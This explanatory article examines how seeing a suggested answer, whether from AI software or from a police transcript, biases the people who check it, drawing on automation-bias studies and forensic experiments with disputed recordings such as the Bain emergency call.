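# How an AI's suggested answer influences the person who checks it

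## What is a primed checker, and why should checking be independent?

Much of the work people do with AI systems is checking. Software proposes a transcript, a diagnosis or a label, and a person decides whether to accept it. That person usually sees the proposed answer while judging it, which can change what they perceive, estimate or bother to question. They may then approve a wrong answer that they would not have given unprompted. Phoneticians, psychologists and survey statisticians have studied this problem under different names.

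A caller on a noisy street leaves a voice message saying "meet me at the back". Speech recognition software transcribes this as "meet me at the bank". A clerk listens to the message twice with the text on the screen and marks the transcript as correct, so the file now records a person's approval of the machine's answer.

The transcript here is the *suggestion*, an answer from a person or a machine that someone sees before or while judging. The clerk is the *checker*, the person who decides whether the suggestion is correct. If she had written down what she heard before opening the transcript, she would have made a *cold judgment*, which is a judgment recorded before seeing any suggestion.

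Survey statisticians distinguish two ways of organising such a check. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) defines *dependent verification* as a check in which the verifier has access to the original result and reviews it for errors, as the clerk does. In *independent verification* the verifier has no such access. A second clerk would transcribe the message from scratch, and someone would then compare the two versions. Lyberg and colleagues point out that this costs more, is harder to run and still lets errors through. The second clerk may also mishear the word, but not because of the first transcript.

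A dependent check can fail in two ways. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) calls it *undercorrection* when a checker accepts a wrong suggestion and *overcorrection* when a checker rejects a right one. The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the checker accepts, and the overcorrection rate is the share of right suggestions that the checker rejects. Separate rates reveal failures that overall accuracy can hide. If 95 per cent of the transcripts are right, a clerk who approves everything without listening is 95 per cent accurate but has an undercorrection rate of 100 per cent.

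### Five reasons for agreeing

The clerk may have approved "bank" because she heard "bank". This is *priming*: a change in what a person perceives or judges, caused by earlier exposure to a suggestion and usually unnoticed. The noise covers the part of the sound that separates the two words, and the word she has just read settles the matter. Fraser (2018), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, tested for this effect with a covert recording from a real murder trial and a phrase that was simply made up. Asking the clerk whether she is sure will not help much, since Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, found that listeners' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. A better test is to tell her that the words on the screen come from some other recording. If she still writes "bank", trust in the software is not the explanation.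 (She might still be reporting the word without really hearing it, and it takes more elaborate tests to rule that out.)

*Anchoring* is a judgment ending up too close to a value or option seen first. It is easiest to see with quantities. Suppose the software also lists eight voices in the background, where the clerk on her own would have said four, and she settles on six. Researchers on advice-taking measure the shift with the weight of advice:

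weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

For the clerk that is (6 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.5. A value of 0 would mean that she ignored the software, and 1 that she adopted its figure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of the second round, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier figure 0.55. Such a partial shift could also come from sensible use of advice, so the strict test for anchoring uses a number that carries no information about the answer, such as the file number at the top of the clerk's screen. If that number pulls her count of voices, sensible use of advice can't explain the shift.

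She may also have heard "back" clearly but deferred because she assumed the software had picked up something she missed. *Automation bias* means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. To test for it, a researcher could show checkers the same words labelled as the work of a trainee known to be exactly as accurate as the software. If approvals drop, the machine's reputation caused the difference.

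The usual measure of automation bias is cruder. Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which an expert working alone had been on the correct side of a clinical threshold (25 per cent tumour cells), the AI was on the wrong side, and the expert ended up on the wrong side too. They found 38 such cases in 560 judgments, about 7 per cent. The count includes these changes whatever caused them. An expert pulled only part of the way towards the AI's figure could also cross the threshold, so the 7 per cent and the 0.44 partly measure the same shift.

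*Effort* can also lead a checker to accept a wrong answer. The button for "correct" closes the file, while the button for "incorrect" opens a box in which the clerk must type the right words. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra work by having 2,784 participants check greenhouse gas figures, supposedly read by an AI from tables in company reports. A random selection of the participants had to supply the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. Priming cannot explain the difference, because both groups saw the same suggestions. The requirement also reduced overcorrection, so overall accuracy did not fall (68 per cent with the requirement, 66 without), and accuracy alone would not have shown the increase in undercorrection.

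The last possibility is *learning from a good source*. If the software gets 19 out of 20 such recordings right and the clerk can't decide by listening, it is sensible to accept its suggestion because she will make fewer mistakes. If this explains checkers' behaviour, they should agree more often when the source has a better record and less often when their own evidence is stronger. Beck and colleagues varied the record by making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong, but this made no real difference to how people handled the next seven. A difference would be expected if people were updating on the AI's performance, although three items may be too few to change a settled opinion. Participants who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier did catch more errors. This fits an explanation based on trust, although researchers can't assign attitudes at random.

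The pathology result may also reflect reasonable learning. Rosbach and colleagues cite a benchmark on which a rational person would move about 50 per cent of the way towards advice that is well meant and independent of their own estimate, while people typically move about 30 per cent. The pathology study's weight of 0.44 lies between the two, so it does not prove a mistake. The AI's pull weakened but did not vanish when its figures were poor, which is more worrying, but an expert who could not spot the poor figures would behave the same way.

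Agreeing with a suggestion is sometimes rational, so the case for independence depends on what the check is for. If the aim is the best final estimate, showing the suggestion can help. Without time pressure, the pathologists' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points once they could see the AI's figure. But suppose a lawyer later reads the file and treats the transcript and the clerk's approval as two pieces of evidence. If the clerk approved because she trusted the software, the lawyer is counting the software twice, even if the clerk's trust was reasonable. The approval's value as evidence depends on how often she would also have approved a wrong transcript. A cold judgment avoids the conflict between getting the best estimate and independent evidence, since the clerk can record what she hears, then look at the transcript and change her mind, with both versions on file.

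### Why a missed error does not prove priming

Suppose 100 clerks check the message and 70 of them approve "bank". Perhaps the transcript misled them, or perhaps the traffic noise makes "back" sound like "bank" to almost anyone. To find out, we need a *blind arm*, a group that does the same task without seeing the suggestion. If 68 out of 100 blind clerks also write "bank", the transcript had almost no effect. If 10 do, the transcript accounts for about 60 of the 70 approvals.

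Blind clerks will also make other mistakes, which need to be counted separately. If 60 of them get the word wrong but their answers are scattered over "bag", "barn", "park" and "bank", the recording is hard, but the transcript has still turned scattered errors into one shared error. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work with this pattern, in which people who label data from scratch make more random errors and people who correct a machine's labels make more systematic ones. Shared errors are more troublesome because checkers who agree with one another look reliable.

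The two groups should also differ only in whether they see the suggested transcript. If the blind clerks write the sentence down while the others only press a button, the comparison mixes the effect of the transcript with the difference between producing an answer and approving one. Having both groups write down what they hear solves this. Random assignment guards against one group being better at making out speech.

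Many striking figures come without such a comparison. In the survey operations that Lyberg and colleagues describe, coders who checked other coders' work missed at least half of the errors. This is a strong reason to distrust the procedure, but it does not show how many of those errors a coder starting from scratch would also have made. In the emissions study, participants caught 82 per cent of spelling errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. For one table, the AI's suggestion was correct, but only 21 per cent of participants judged it correctly, because doing so took specialist knowledge of how companies account for electricity. These mistakes came from the difficulty of the item and not from deference, since the participants who made them rejected the AI's answer. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no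 condition without suggestions, so their data cannot separate difficulty from the influence of the suggestions in the errors that people missed.

The pathology experiment comes closer, since each expert judged every image alone first. But people's estimates vary from one look to the next, so some of the 38 overturned judgments would presumably have crossed the threshold even without the AI. The experiment had no group that judged the images alone twice, which would have shown how many.

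*Just Put a Human in the Loop* (2025) did include a human baseline. Its 410 annotators labelled text for subjective qualities, and those who saw a language model's suggestions produced a distribution of labels closer to the model's own. They were also more confident, but no faster. The baseline makes it hard to attribute the shift to task difficulty, but any of the five reasons could still explain it. Comparison with people who saw no suggestions shows that the suggestions mattered, but not how. To find out how, a study must also vary the suggestion's label, how hard it is to reject, or the source's track record.

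### Perceptual priming and the "social priming" controversy

Readers may know the word "priming" from a controversy in psychology. In 1996 the psychologist John Bargh reported that people who had been working with words associated with old age walked more slowly on leaving the laboratory. The words included "bingo", "wrinkle" and "Florida", according to Scientific American's *What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming*. The effect was very large. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) puts it at 1.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.79 in a repeat within the same article. FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists two attempts by others to reproduce the effect, both of which failed.

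The wider replication record is no better. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) covers 70 close replications of social priming findings. Only 17 per cent found a significant effect in the original direction. Teams that included an original author succeeded in 12 of 18 attempts. Independent teams succeeded in none of 52, and their average effect was practically zero. Mac Giolla and colleagues conclude that advocates of social priming now bear the burden of proof, which seems right given these results.

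These doubts do not apply to the clerk, partly because the claim about her is much more modest. Reading "nurse" makes people quicker to recognise "doctor", because the first word makes related words easier to access. Social priming, as Mac Giolla and colleagues explain, is the further claim that this easier access also changes behaviour such as walking speed. The claim about the clerk is only that reading "bank" affects which word she hears when the sound might be "bank". She can see the transcript, whereas the link to old age was hidden from Bargh's participants, but she does not notice the transcript's effect on what she hears.

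The evidence differs in quality too. Sherman and Rivers (2021), in *There's Nothing Social about Social Priming*, reject the label because they see nothing social about effects such as walking slowly, and they attribute much of the difference to experimental design. The walking studies had 15 people per condition and one critical measurement per person. In a standard word-recognition experiment, each participant responds to both related and unrelated words over many trials, and so serves as their own comparison. Sherman and Rivers calculated that such an experiment needs 17 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, but would need 602 if it used separate groups and a single trial per person.

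Sceptics of social priming accept this distinction. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, which reports failed attempts to reproduce another Bargh-type finding, calls some priming effects "undoubtedly robust". One of its examples resembles the clerk's situation. People name a briefly flashed word more accurately if they have just seen a related one. Researchers have directly replicated these perceptual effects many times, but the effects don't show that priming can make someone hear a false sentence in a recording. Testing that claim requires experiments with real recordings, and small samples or a missing blind arm would weaken those experiments too.

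## What do listeners hear when they are shown a wrong transcript?

The best-known recording in this research is a call to an ambulance service. In 1994 David Bain rang 111, New Zealand's emergency number, and said that he had just found his parents and siblings dead at home. A jury convicted him of the murders a year later, but the Privy Council in London quashed the convictions in 2007. While preparing for the retrial, a detective took the recording to a sound studio in Dunedin, where he, or possibly one of the studio's staff, noticed something in four seconds of heavy breathing that sounded like "I shot the prick".

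Nobody had mentioned those words at the first trial, and Thomas Dempsey, the ambulance officer who took the call, had not heard them. The Otago Daily Times' *Sounds on 111 call irrelevant* reports that Dempsey replayed the tape in 2007 after learning of the phrase, heard "I shot the prick I shot", and was "stunned" that he had missed it before.

The prosecution sent the recording to two forensic speech scientists in Britain, Peter French and Philip Harrison. Bain's lawyer read out parts of their report at the hearing recorded in the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *David Cullen Bain v The Queen* (2009). They could not rule out the disputed words, "I shot the prick", but they thought the sounds could equally be an out-breath that resembled them, and they considered it "unsafe" to put the interpretation to a jury. French added that he would not have included the words in a transcript, though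 he knew the phrase before he began and so did not hear the recording unprimed. Another specialist suggested "I can't breathe". The linguist Bronwen Innes thought that most people would hear the disputed phrase only if they expected to. Fraser and Kinoshita write that the experts on both sides agreed the phrase was inaccurate, which goes further than French and Harrison, who held that nobody could tell.

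Four judges listened to the recording, one in the High Court and three in the Court of Appeal. Both courts decided that the jury could hear it, as long as nobody told them which words to listen for. The Court of Appeal judges knew the phrase when they listened. In a passage that the NZ Herald quotes, they said that to someone who knew the phrase, the sounds could "undoubtedly be heard" as a confession. They also found it interesting that almost nobody who didn't know the phrase had heard one.

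On 6 March 2009, in *Bain v R* (2009), the five judges of the Supreme Court of New Zealand excluded the disputed material without listening to it and ordered its removal from the recording. The legal commentary *Sounds and unsoundness* (2009) explains that they split three to two on whether the sounds were relevant evidence. All five agreed that the sounds had little value as proof and could seriously prejudice the jury. Two said the suggested phrase might affect how jurors saw the other evidence even if they decided Bain had not said it. The jury at the retrial did not hear the four seconds and acquitted Bain on 5 June, as RNZ's *Bain's 111 recording released* (2009) reported.

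Price (2009), in *Breathless reporting?*, noticed that all four judges who listened to the tape admitted it as evidence, while the judges who excluded it had relied on the experts and on legal argument. The four who listened may have been primed to hear the suggested phrase, but they might also have ruled the same way without hearing the tape, because they were deciding whether the meaning of the sounds was a question for the jury. The trial judge said that his own view of the words did not matter. We need experiments to find out how the phrase affects what listeners hear.

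### The Bain call as an experiment

After the acquittal, the High Court released the recording, so researchers could test how a jury might have interpreted it. In *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011) played it to 190 people and tracked what they heard as they learned more of the evidence in the case. Partway through, they randomly split the listeners into two groups and suggested the incriminating phrase to only one group.

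Virtually nobody in either group heard "I shot the prick" until the researchers suggested it. When they suggested it to one group, about 30 per cent of that group heard it, according to Fraser's summary of *Interpretation of a Crisis Call* (2011). Everyone then received the "full story" of the case, including the experts' rejection of the phrase and Bain's acquittal. About half of those who had heard the phrase after the suggestion still heard it.

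The other group first came across the phrase in this full story, which also told them that the experts had rejected it. Even so, 14 per cent of them heard it, about the same share as in the first group at the end of the experiment (half of 30 per cent is 15). So the earlier exposure, without any warning, seems to have made little lasting difference. The correction could not remove the effect of having met the phrase at all. This makes false transcripts difficult to correct, because it is hard to tell people that a phrase is wrong without telling them the phrase.

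People who heard the phrase were also more likely to say that Bain was guilty, despite knowing that a jury had acquitted him. This does not show that the phrase changed their verdicts. Participants who said at the start that they did not trust the caller also tended to find him guilty, and distrust could make someone more likely both to hear a confession and to convict. Comparing the two random groups can't rule this out, because both had been exposed to the phrase by the time they gave their final verdicts. The study would have needed a third group that was never exposed to it.

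Fraser and Kinoshita tested the suggestion without the story. Their 50 participants, all students at the Australian National University, listened to a 15-second extract on three occasions and could replay it as often as they liked. On the first occasion, they listened without a suggestion and wrote down any words they heard in the disputed section. Before each of the other two, they read a suggestion about what the caller was saying. Half read "I shot the prick" first and "I can't breathe" second, and the other half read them in the opposite order.

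None of the students heard "I shot the prick" before it was suggested. About half accepted it when it was the first suggestion, nearly all of them with some confidence. About half also accepted it when it came second, although 84 per cent of that group had just accepted "I can't breathe", which has very different words and sounds. The suggestions also made people more likely to hear speech of some kind, as the share who heard no words at all fell from 38 per cent to 14 per cent after the first suggestion and 12 per cent after the second. If the four seconds of audio contain only breathing, the people who initially heard no words were right, and most of them changed their answer after the suggestions.

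"I can't breathe" is the more plausible phrase, since about a third of the students heard it without any help. Yet half the group accepted it and then accepted "I shot the prick" a few minutes later. Of the students who accepted "I shot the prick" first, all but one changed their answer when they read "I can't breathe". Students usually favored the phrase they had read last.

Fraser and Kinoshita also argue that the bad suggestion makes people less receptive to a better one afterwards. "I can't breathe" persuaded 84 per cent of the students who saw it first, but only 68 per cent of those who had already seen "I shot the prick". Each group had 25 students, so the difference is 21 against 17, which could easily be chance. This part of the argument needs a larger experiment.

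The wording of the question is a more serious weakness. Fraser and Kinoshita told the students that some people think they hear the phrase, then asked whether the caller "might have said" it. French, the prosecution's own expert, would have had to answer yes, since he could not rule the words out. A student could also say yes to both phrases without changing their mind. "About half" is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how many students actually heard the words. An experiment with a different recording provides more convincing evidence, because many people wrote the false phrase down themselves when asked to transcribe the whole recording.

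### A pact and a bank account

That recording comes from an Australian murder trial. A court had already convicted one man of the murder, and the prosecution accused a second of planning it with him. Police had secretly recorded the second man whispering, and a detective transcribed one phrase as "at the start we made a pact". The verdict depended on whether the two men had agreed to commit the murder or only to conceal it, which would have made the second man guilty of a much less serious crime. The jury convicted the second man of murder, and he received a thirty-year sentence.

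In *Forensic Transcription*, Fraser describes reviewing the recording in 2011, when it was too late for an appeal. She concluded that neither the sounds nor the rhythm of the whisper fitted the detective's phrase, which was the only direct evidence of any pact. Her analysis is one expert's opinion, but other listeners' responses support it. She reports that many hundreds of people have heard the recording in her research, and none has come up with anything like the phrase unprompted.

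In *The power and persistence of contextual priming*, Fraser and Stevenson (2014) used this recording to test how a story about the case changes the effect of a transcript. In both of their experiments, people listened first without a transcript, then with the detective's version and some alternatives. Participants in one experiment knew nothing about the case, while those in the other were first given a story resembling the one told at the trial, including the question that the recording was supposed to settle. The detective's phrase had a weak but statistically significant effect on people who hadn't been given the story, whereas a majority of those who had been given it accepted the phrase. Because these were separate experiments, differences between the two groups of participants could explain some of this difference, though it is in the expected direction.

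Using the story to interpret the recording can be reasonable, because people understand everyday speech partly by knowing what it is likely to be about, and a true story would make them more accurate. But many participants then relied on the phrase when they judged whether the speaker was guilty, apparently without noticing that they had accepted the phrase because of the story. A jury that does this counts the prosecution's account twice, once as an account and once as a recording that seems to confirm it. The lawyer made the same mistake with the clerk's approved voice message, except that here the same person makes both judgments.

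In the 2018 experiment mentioned earlier, Fraser took a one-minute excerpt of the same recording and invented the phrase "Adelaide bank account" for a different part of it, because the rhythm of a few whispered syllables vaguely suggested those words. First, 76 native English speakers with at least average hearing transcribed the whole minute in four 15-second sections, without any suggested wording. Their transcripts show how bad the recording is. In the third section, 93 per cent wrote "money", but they agreed on little else, and their versions of the surrounding words included a barbecue, mortgages and the Amish. In the second section, one person wrote "Adelaide bank account" and another 19 wrote "bank account".

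The survey software then randomly assigned 37 of the listeners to find "Adelaide bank account" in the recording and the other 39 to find "at the start we made a pact". Of the 37, 25 said that they definitely heard "Adelaide bank account" and the other 12 said that they thought they did. Asking people to find a phrase implies that it is there, so this result on its own has the same problem as "might have said".

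Better evidence comes from the next step, in which Fraser invited everybody to transcribe the minute again if they wished. Of the 30 people in the bank account group who did so, 24 (80 per cent) wrote the full invented phrase. Of the 31 in the pact group who did so, four (13 per cent) wrote "Adelaide bank account", although nobody had suggested it to them. The pact group therefore serves as a control for the bank account phrase, and the difference of 67 percentage points can be attributed to the suggestion.

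About a fifth of each group skipped the second transcription, and they may have been the doubtful ones. If none of them would have written the phrase, the figures become 24 out of 37 and 4 out of 39, or 65 per cent against 10 per cent. The gap shrinks to 55 points, which is still very large.

The suggestion also changed what people heard in a part of the recording that it did not refer to. Before seeing any suggestion, 2 of the 76 listeners wrote "bank" in the first section. After reading "Adelaide bank account", 11 of 30 wrote "bank" in that section, compared with 1 of 31 in the pact group. Several people said they could make out more now that they knew what the conversation was about. This is a separate danger for anyone who checks transcripts, because one wrong phrase can lead them to introduce new errors elsewhere.

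The pact phrase was much less persuasive. Fraser reports in the results that 11 of the 39 people asked to find it (28 per cent) did so in the right section, but gives the figure as 31 per cent in the discussion, which makes no difference to the argument. Seven of the 31 people who transcribed again wrote the phrase in full. Nobody had done so before it was suggested, and nobody in the other group did.

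The bank account phrase probably did better because it was closer to what people were already inclined to hear. A quarter of them had written "bank account" before anyone suggested it. The weak result for the pact phrase supports Fraser's view that you can't make people hear whatever you like. A wrong transcript is most likely to get past a checker when it fits the rhythm of the sounds and the subject of the conversation.

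The detective's transcript suggests that expectations also affect which phrase a person comes up with. The murder case involved money, banks and a connection with Adelaide, so "Adelaide bank account" would have been easy to hear and useful to the prosecution. The detective didn't hear that phrase, but he seems to have been listening for a pact, and he transcribed part of the same whispering as another reference to one.

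Fraser recruited the listeners through email lists and personal contacts, and anyone who gave up on the first transcription dropped out of the results. We therefore can't assume that 80 per cent of the general public would write the phrase, but the random assignment still makes the comparison between the groups fair. Fraser accepts that nobody knows what the speaker said. She thinks it unlikely that he said "Adelaide bank account", because the phrase ignores the syllables before, between and after the ones that suggest it, and 23 of the 24 people who wrote it could not offer any words around it.

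The same doubt affects the Bain experiments. Morrison and Hoy (2012), in *What did Bain really say?*, tried to reduce it by measuring one consonant in the call and calculating how probable its acoustic properties would be if Bain had said one phrase or the other. They called the analysis preliminary. Even a perfect version would only compare the two phrases, and Bain may have said neither.

The finding that suggestions change people's answers still holds, but this uncertainty means we can't be sure the changed answers are mistakes. Testing listeners on a recording with no speech in it would settle that question.

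### Hearing words where there is no speech

The makers of a true crime documentary enhanced some unintelligible audio and claimed that it now revealed four incriminating phrases. Fraser tested both versions and found that nobody heard the phrases in either one without being prompted, but people were more likely to accept the suggested phrases when they listened to the enhanced version. Conor Clements later analysed that version in *Forensic audio in context*, an honours thesis at the University of Melbourne, and found hardly any identifiable speech sounds. There is also good independent evidence that the audio isn't speech at all.

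Clements recruited 182 people and played them this enhanced version throughout. Before they saw any suggested phrases, only 10 could offer an opinion about any words, and those who wrote words down all wrote different ones. (Clements reports the 10 as 6.6 per cent, which implies a total of about 152, so the percentages evidently leave some participants out.) One group then read the documentary's phrases, and another read four phrases that Clements had made up. A majority reported hearing each of three phrases from the documentary: 70 per cent reported "Help me Jesus", 67 per cent "We're not speaking to you" and 58 per cent "What did you find?". The invented phrases also influenced listeners, but less strongly. Clements thinks this may be because they matched the individual sounds of the documentary's phrases but not their rhythm and melody.

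No group kept listening without a suggestion. This probably matters little, since hardly anyone had heard any words, and few listeners would come up with "Help me Jesus" on their own. A better objection is that agreeing to a suggested phrase is easy, as it was in the Bain experiment, and some of those who agreed may have been obliging rather than convinced.

In the next stage, Clements told half of the participants that they were about to hear an enhanced version of the audio, although it was exactly the same as before. The other half were only asked to listen again. Acceptance of the false phrases rose in both groups, and it rose more in the group that was only asked to listen again. With these sounds, a second or third hearing gave people another chance to find the words they had read, although most of us would expect it to expose the mistake.

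Clements then asked whether a man, a woman or a child was speaking each phrase. This was a leading question, because there were probably no speakers. People who had read the documentary's phrases were more willing to answer it than people who had read the invented ones. Those who answered were supplying details about the voices as well as the words. Participants with some linguistics training were just as susceptible as the rest, and on average more confident.

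### What the courts do to prevent this

Lawyers have long known that police transcripts contain errors, and have procedures for dealing with them. *Acoustic injustice* (Fraser and Loakes, 2020) describes the Australian system, which dates from a 1987 High Court decision. When a recording is too indistinct for jurors to follow, the prosecution may give them a transcript, usually written by a detective on the case. The law treats the detective as an "ad hoc expert" on the ground that repeated listening has given him special knowledge of the recording. The defence is supposed to check the transcript and raise any disagreement. If the two sides can't settle it, the judge listens to the recording without the jury and can exclude a transcript that seems misleading. Otherwise the jury may receive competing versions and choose between them. Finally, the judge tells the jurors that the recording is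 the evidence and that they must reach their own view of it, using the transcript only as an aid.

The 2011 experiment suggests that many jurors can't do what this final instruction requires, which is to use or disregard the transcript at will. Its participants were told that experts had rejected the phrase, which is a much stronger warning than jurors receive, yet about half of those who had heard it continued to hear it. An instruction that leaves open whether the transcript is right would presumably have less effect. In the passage that Price quotes, Justice McGrath, one of the judges in the Bain case, thought that jurors might give the sounds too much weight "even with appropriate direction".

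Giving the jury competing transcripts relies on jurors comparing each one with the recording and keeping the better one. Fraser and Kinoshita's students could do this, with unlimited replays and only minutes between the two versions, but many followed whichever they had read last. Competing transcripts are also unsuitable when nobody can make out the words. A choice between "I shot the prick" and "I can't breathe" encourages jurors to settle on one of them, and the students became much less likely to say that they heard no words at all.

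A judge who listens personally has usually read the transcript already, so the check is a form of dependent verification. If the transcript has influenced what the judge hears, its words will seem to be in the recording, and the transcript will seem harmless. The University of Melbourne's Research Hub for Language in Forensic Evidence, which Fraser directs, considers it a misconception that responsible listeners can evaluate a transcript by checking it carefully against indistinct audio. Fraser and Kinoshita see no reason to think that judges resist priming better than students do. This is a reasonable inference, but none of these experiments tested judges.

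Many hours of listening do not guarantee that the detective hears the words correctly either. Clements's participants accepted more false phrases after listening again, and a detective who replays a recording while believing a particular theory of the crime is in a similar position. Fraser and Loakes say it is quite possible to be wrong every time. They argue that detectives make out more than other people mainly because they know more about the case, which helps when their information is right and misleads them when it is wrong.

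In the pact trial, all of these protections failed together. Fraser recounts that the judge confirmed that the detective had listened many times, and that the judge also consulted the defence, listened to the recording personally and gave the jury the standard instruction. The defence objected to the transcript but could not offer a more plausible version. This counted against the defence, even though "nobody can tell" may be the most accurate description of a recording like this one. After Fraser reported that the phrase was wrong, the convicted man applied for a review. The authorities refused, saying that the trial had followed the proper procedure and that Fraser's evidence would only have given the jury one more opinion to consider.

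Defenders of the system can point out that jurors, unlike the participants in these experiments, hear lawyers attack the transcript, discuss it with one another, and know that somebody's freedom depends on the answer. Any of these might make them more careful. Fraser and Kinoshita reply that their students had advantages that jurors lack. The students knew that they were taking part in a study of perception, they heard the recording before reading any suggestion, and they knew nothing about the murders. Only an experiment with mock juries that deliberate could show which of these differences matter most. But the law relies on these safeguards to keep misleading transcripts out, without comparable evidence that they do so.

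When a transcript is right, the same process helps jurors hear what the speaker really said, and withholding the transcript would deprive them of good evidence. These experiments can't show how often that happens, because they used phrases that the researchers believed to be false. Fraser wants jurors to have a reliable transcript from the start, and argues that having someone correct the detective's version will not produce one.

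Withholding the transcript would not have solved the problem in the Bain case either. The trial judge had planned to withhold it and let the jurors hear the call with the help of expert witnesses. Bain's lawyer objected that the experts could not discuss the disputed words without priming the jury. The Supreme Court accepted that jurors could not tell on their own whether the sounds were speech, and that the experts could not tell them. It had the four seconds cut from the recording.

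## Does the suggestion change what people perceive, or only what they say?

Someone who reads "I shot the prick" and then agrees that the caller said it may actually hear those words, or may hear the same heavy breathing as before and agree because they have no better answer. The experiments on trial recordings can't fully separate these possibilities, since the researchers had only people's answers. Psychologists have studied the question more directly in the laboratory, using speech that they distort by a known amount, so the speaker's words aren't in dispute.

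### Combining sound with expectation

Fraser points out that in almost any recorded conversation, some words can't be identified from the sound alone. Listeners don't notice because they fill in those words from what they know about the language and the topic.

Sohoglu and Davis (2020), in *Rapid computations of spectrotemporal prediction error support perception of degraded speech*, treat this as a case of Bayesian inference, which is a rule for combining evidence with prior expectation:

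P(word | sound) ∝ P(sound | word) × P(word)

The first term on the right is the fit, meaning how probable this sound would be if the speaker had said the word. The second is how probable the listener thought the word was before hearing anything. The probability of each candidate word is the product of its two terms, divided by the sum of these products for all the candidates.

Suppose the clerk's caller said "back", and the word could only be "back" or "bank". On a clear line, the sound she hears might be 50 times as probable if the word was "back" as if it was "bank". If she has seen no transcript and thinks the two words equally likely, she should be 98 per cent sure of "back" (50 out of 51). Now suppose she first reads "bank" in a transcript from software that gets nine in ten such words right. She should then expect "bank" by 9 to 1, but after hearing the word she should still be 85 per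 cent sure of "back" (50 out of 59).

Street noise changes the result because it covers most of the difference between the two words. The sound might now be only 1.5 times as probable if the word is "back" as if it is "bank". Without a transcript, she should be 60 per cent sure of "back". With the transcript, the probability of "back" falls to 14 per cent (1.5 out of 10.5) and the probability of "bank" rises to 86 per cent.

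| | No transcript | Transcript reads "bank" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line | "back", 98% | "back", 85% |
| Noisy street | "back", 60% | "bank", 86% |

The clerk gives the transcript the same weight in both rows. The transcript determines her answer on the noisy street only because the sound no longer distinguishes the words well. If the software is correct nine times out of ten, she is right to be 86 per cent confident, even though it got this message wrong.

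*Mishearing as a Side Effect of Rational Language Comprehension in Noise* tested this pattern in German. Participants listened to sentences and reported the last word, which differed from another German word by a single consonant or vowel. They reported it accurately in quiet. When there were background voices, they relied more on the rest of the sentence, which led them to report words that made sense but hadn't been spoken. The formula predicts such mishearings in anyone who listens sensibly, whereas earlier researchers had attributed them to poor mental control.

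Listeners can also learn new expectations within a single session. In *Sensory sharpening and semantic prediction errors unify competing models of predictive processing* (2026), 35 people saw a speaker's face and then heard a degraded blend of two words. The odds that they reported a word were about five times higher when it fit that speaker's usual topics. As the experiment went on, this effect grew and people relied less on the sound. Another 35 participants showed the same pattern. Someone who transcribes hours of one person's calls may likewise rely increasingly on what that person usually talks about.

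People probably differ in how far they do this. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026) links a tendency to hallucinate with relying too much on internal expectations, so two clerks who hear equally well may differ in how susceptible they are to a suggestion.

### Whistles and backward speech

A good way to study expectation is to keep the sound the same and change only what the listener knows. Remez, Rubin and colleagues (1981), in *Speech perception without traditional speech cues*, made this possible by replacing a recorded sentence with three pure tones. The tones follow the changing resonances of the speaker's vocal tract but leave out everything else that makes a voice recognizable as one. Davis, in *An Introduction to Sine-Wave Speech*, writes that most people who know nothing about the sounds hear several simultaneous whistles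 or science fiction effects. After hearing the original sentence, they hear the whistles as clear speech.

Knowing only that the tones are speech has some effect. According to *Demos*, a web page from Haskins Laboratories, where Remez and colleagues developed the technique, listeners given no instructions may describe "bad electronic music", while those asked to transcribe a sentence report words. But knowing this helps much less than knowing the sentence. In the 1981 study, 18 listeners got an average of 2.8 out of seven syllables right, according to *Sine-wave speech*, a post to a mailing list for hearing researchers. The post's writer had tried a similar test, and only one or two of about ten people could make out a single word.

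Researchers call the sudden change from hearing noise to hearing speech "pop-out". The effect is dependable enough that *Quantifying the Influence of Lexical Surprisal on Acoustic Speech Encoding* (2026) uses it as a tool. People heard the same degraded speech with and without prior information, so any difference in their brain responses can't come from the sound.

In pop-out experiments, people come to hear the words that the speaker said. In *Subliminal Messages*, Vokey and Read (1985) studied a case in which people heard words that nobody had said. American campaigners claimed that rock records contained satanic messages that anyone could hear by playing the records backward. One pastor demonstrated this to audiences, but always told them what they would hear before he played each passage.

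Vokey and Read recorded Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" and the 23rd Psalm, reversed both recordings, and listened for anything that resembled English. They found six phrases in each, including "I saw Satan" and "Saw a girl with a weasel in her mouth". Then they asked 65 students to listen for the phrases. Half of the phrases the researchers named during each passage came from the other passage, so nothing in the sound matched them. The students agreed with the researchers about whether a phrase was in the passage 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

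So being told what to hear was not enough to make the students hear it. The formula accounts for this because it multiplies expectation by fit. When the fit is close to zero, even a strong expectation has almost no effect.

Listeners did not usually notice a fitting phrase until they were told what it was. After the students had heard the reversed "Jabberwocky" five times, Vokey and Read named one more phrase that fitted the sounds. On the next playing, 83.1 per cent heard it, and 81.5 per cent of those said they had not heard it before. However, they had been listening for other phrases and were answering from memory. A group that was given no phrases and wrote down any English they noticed would have made a better comparison.

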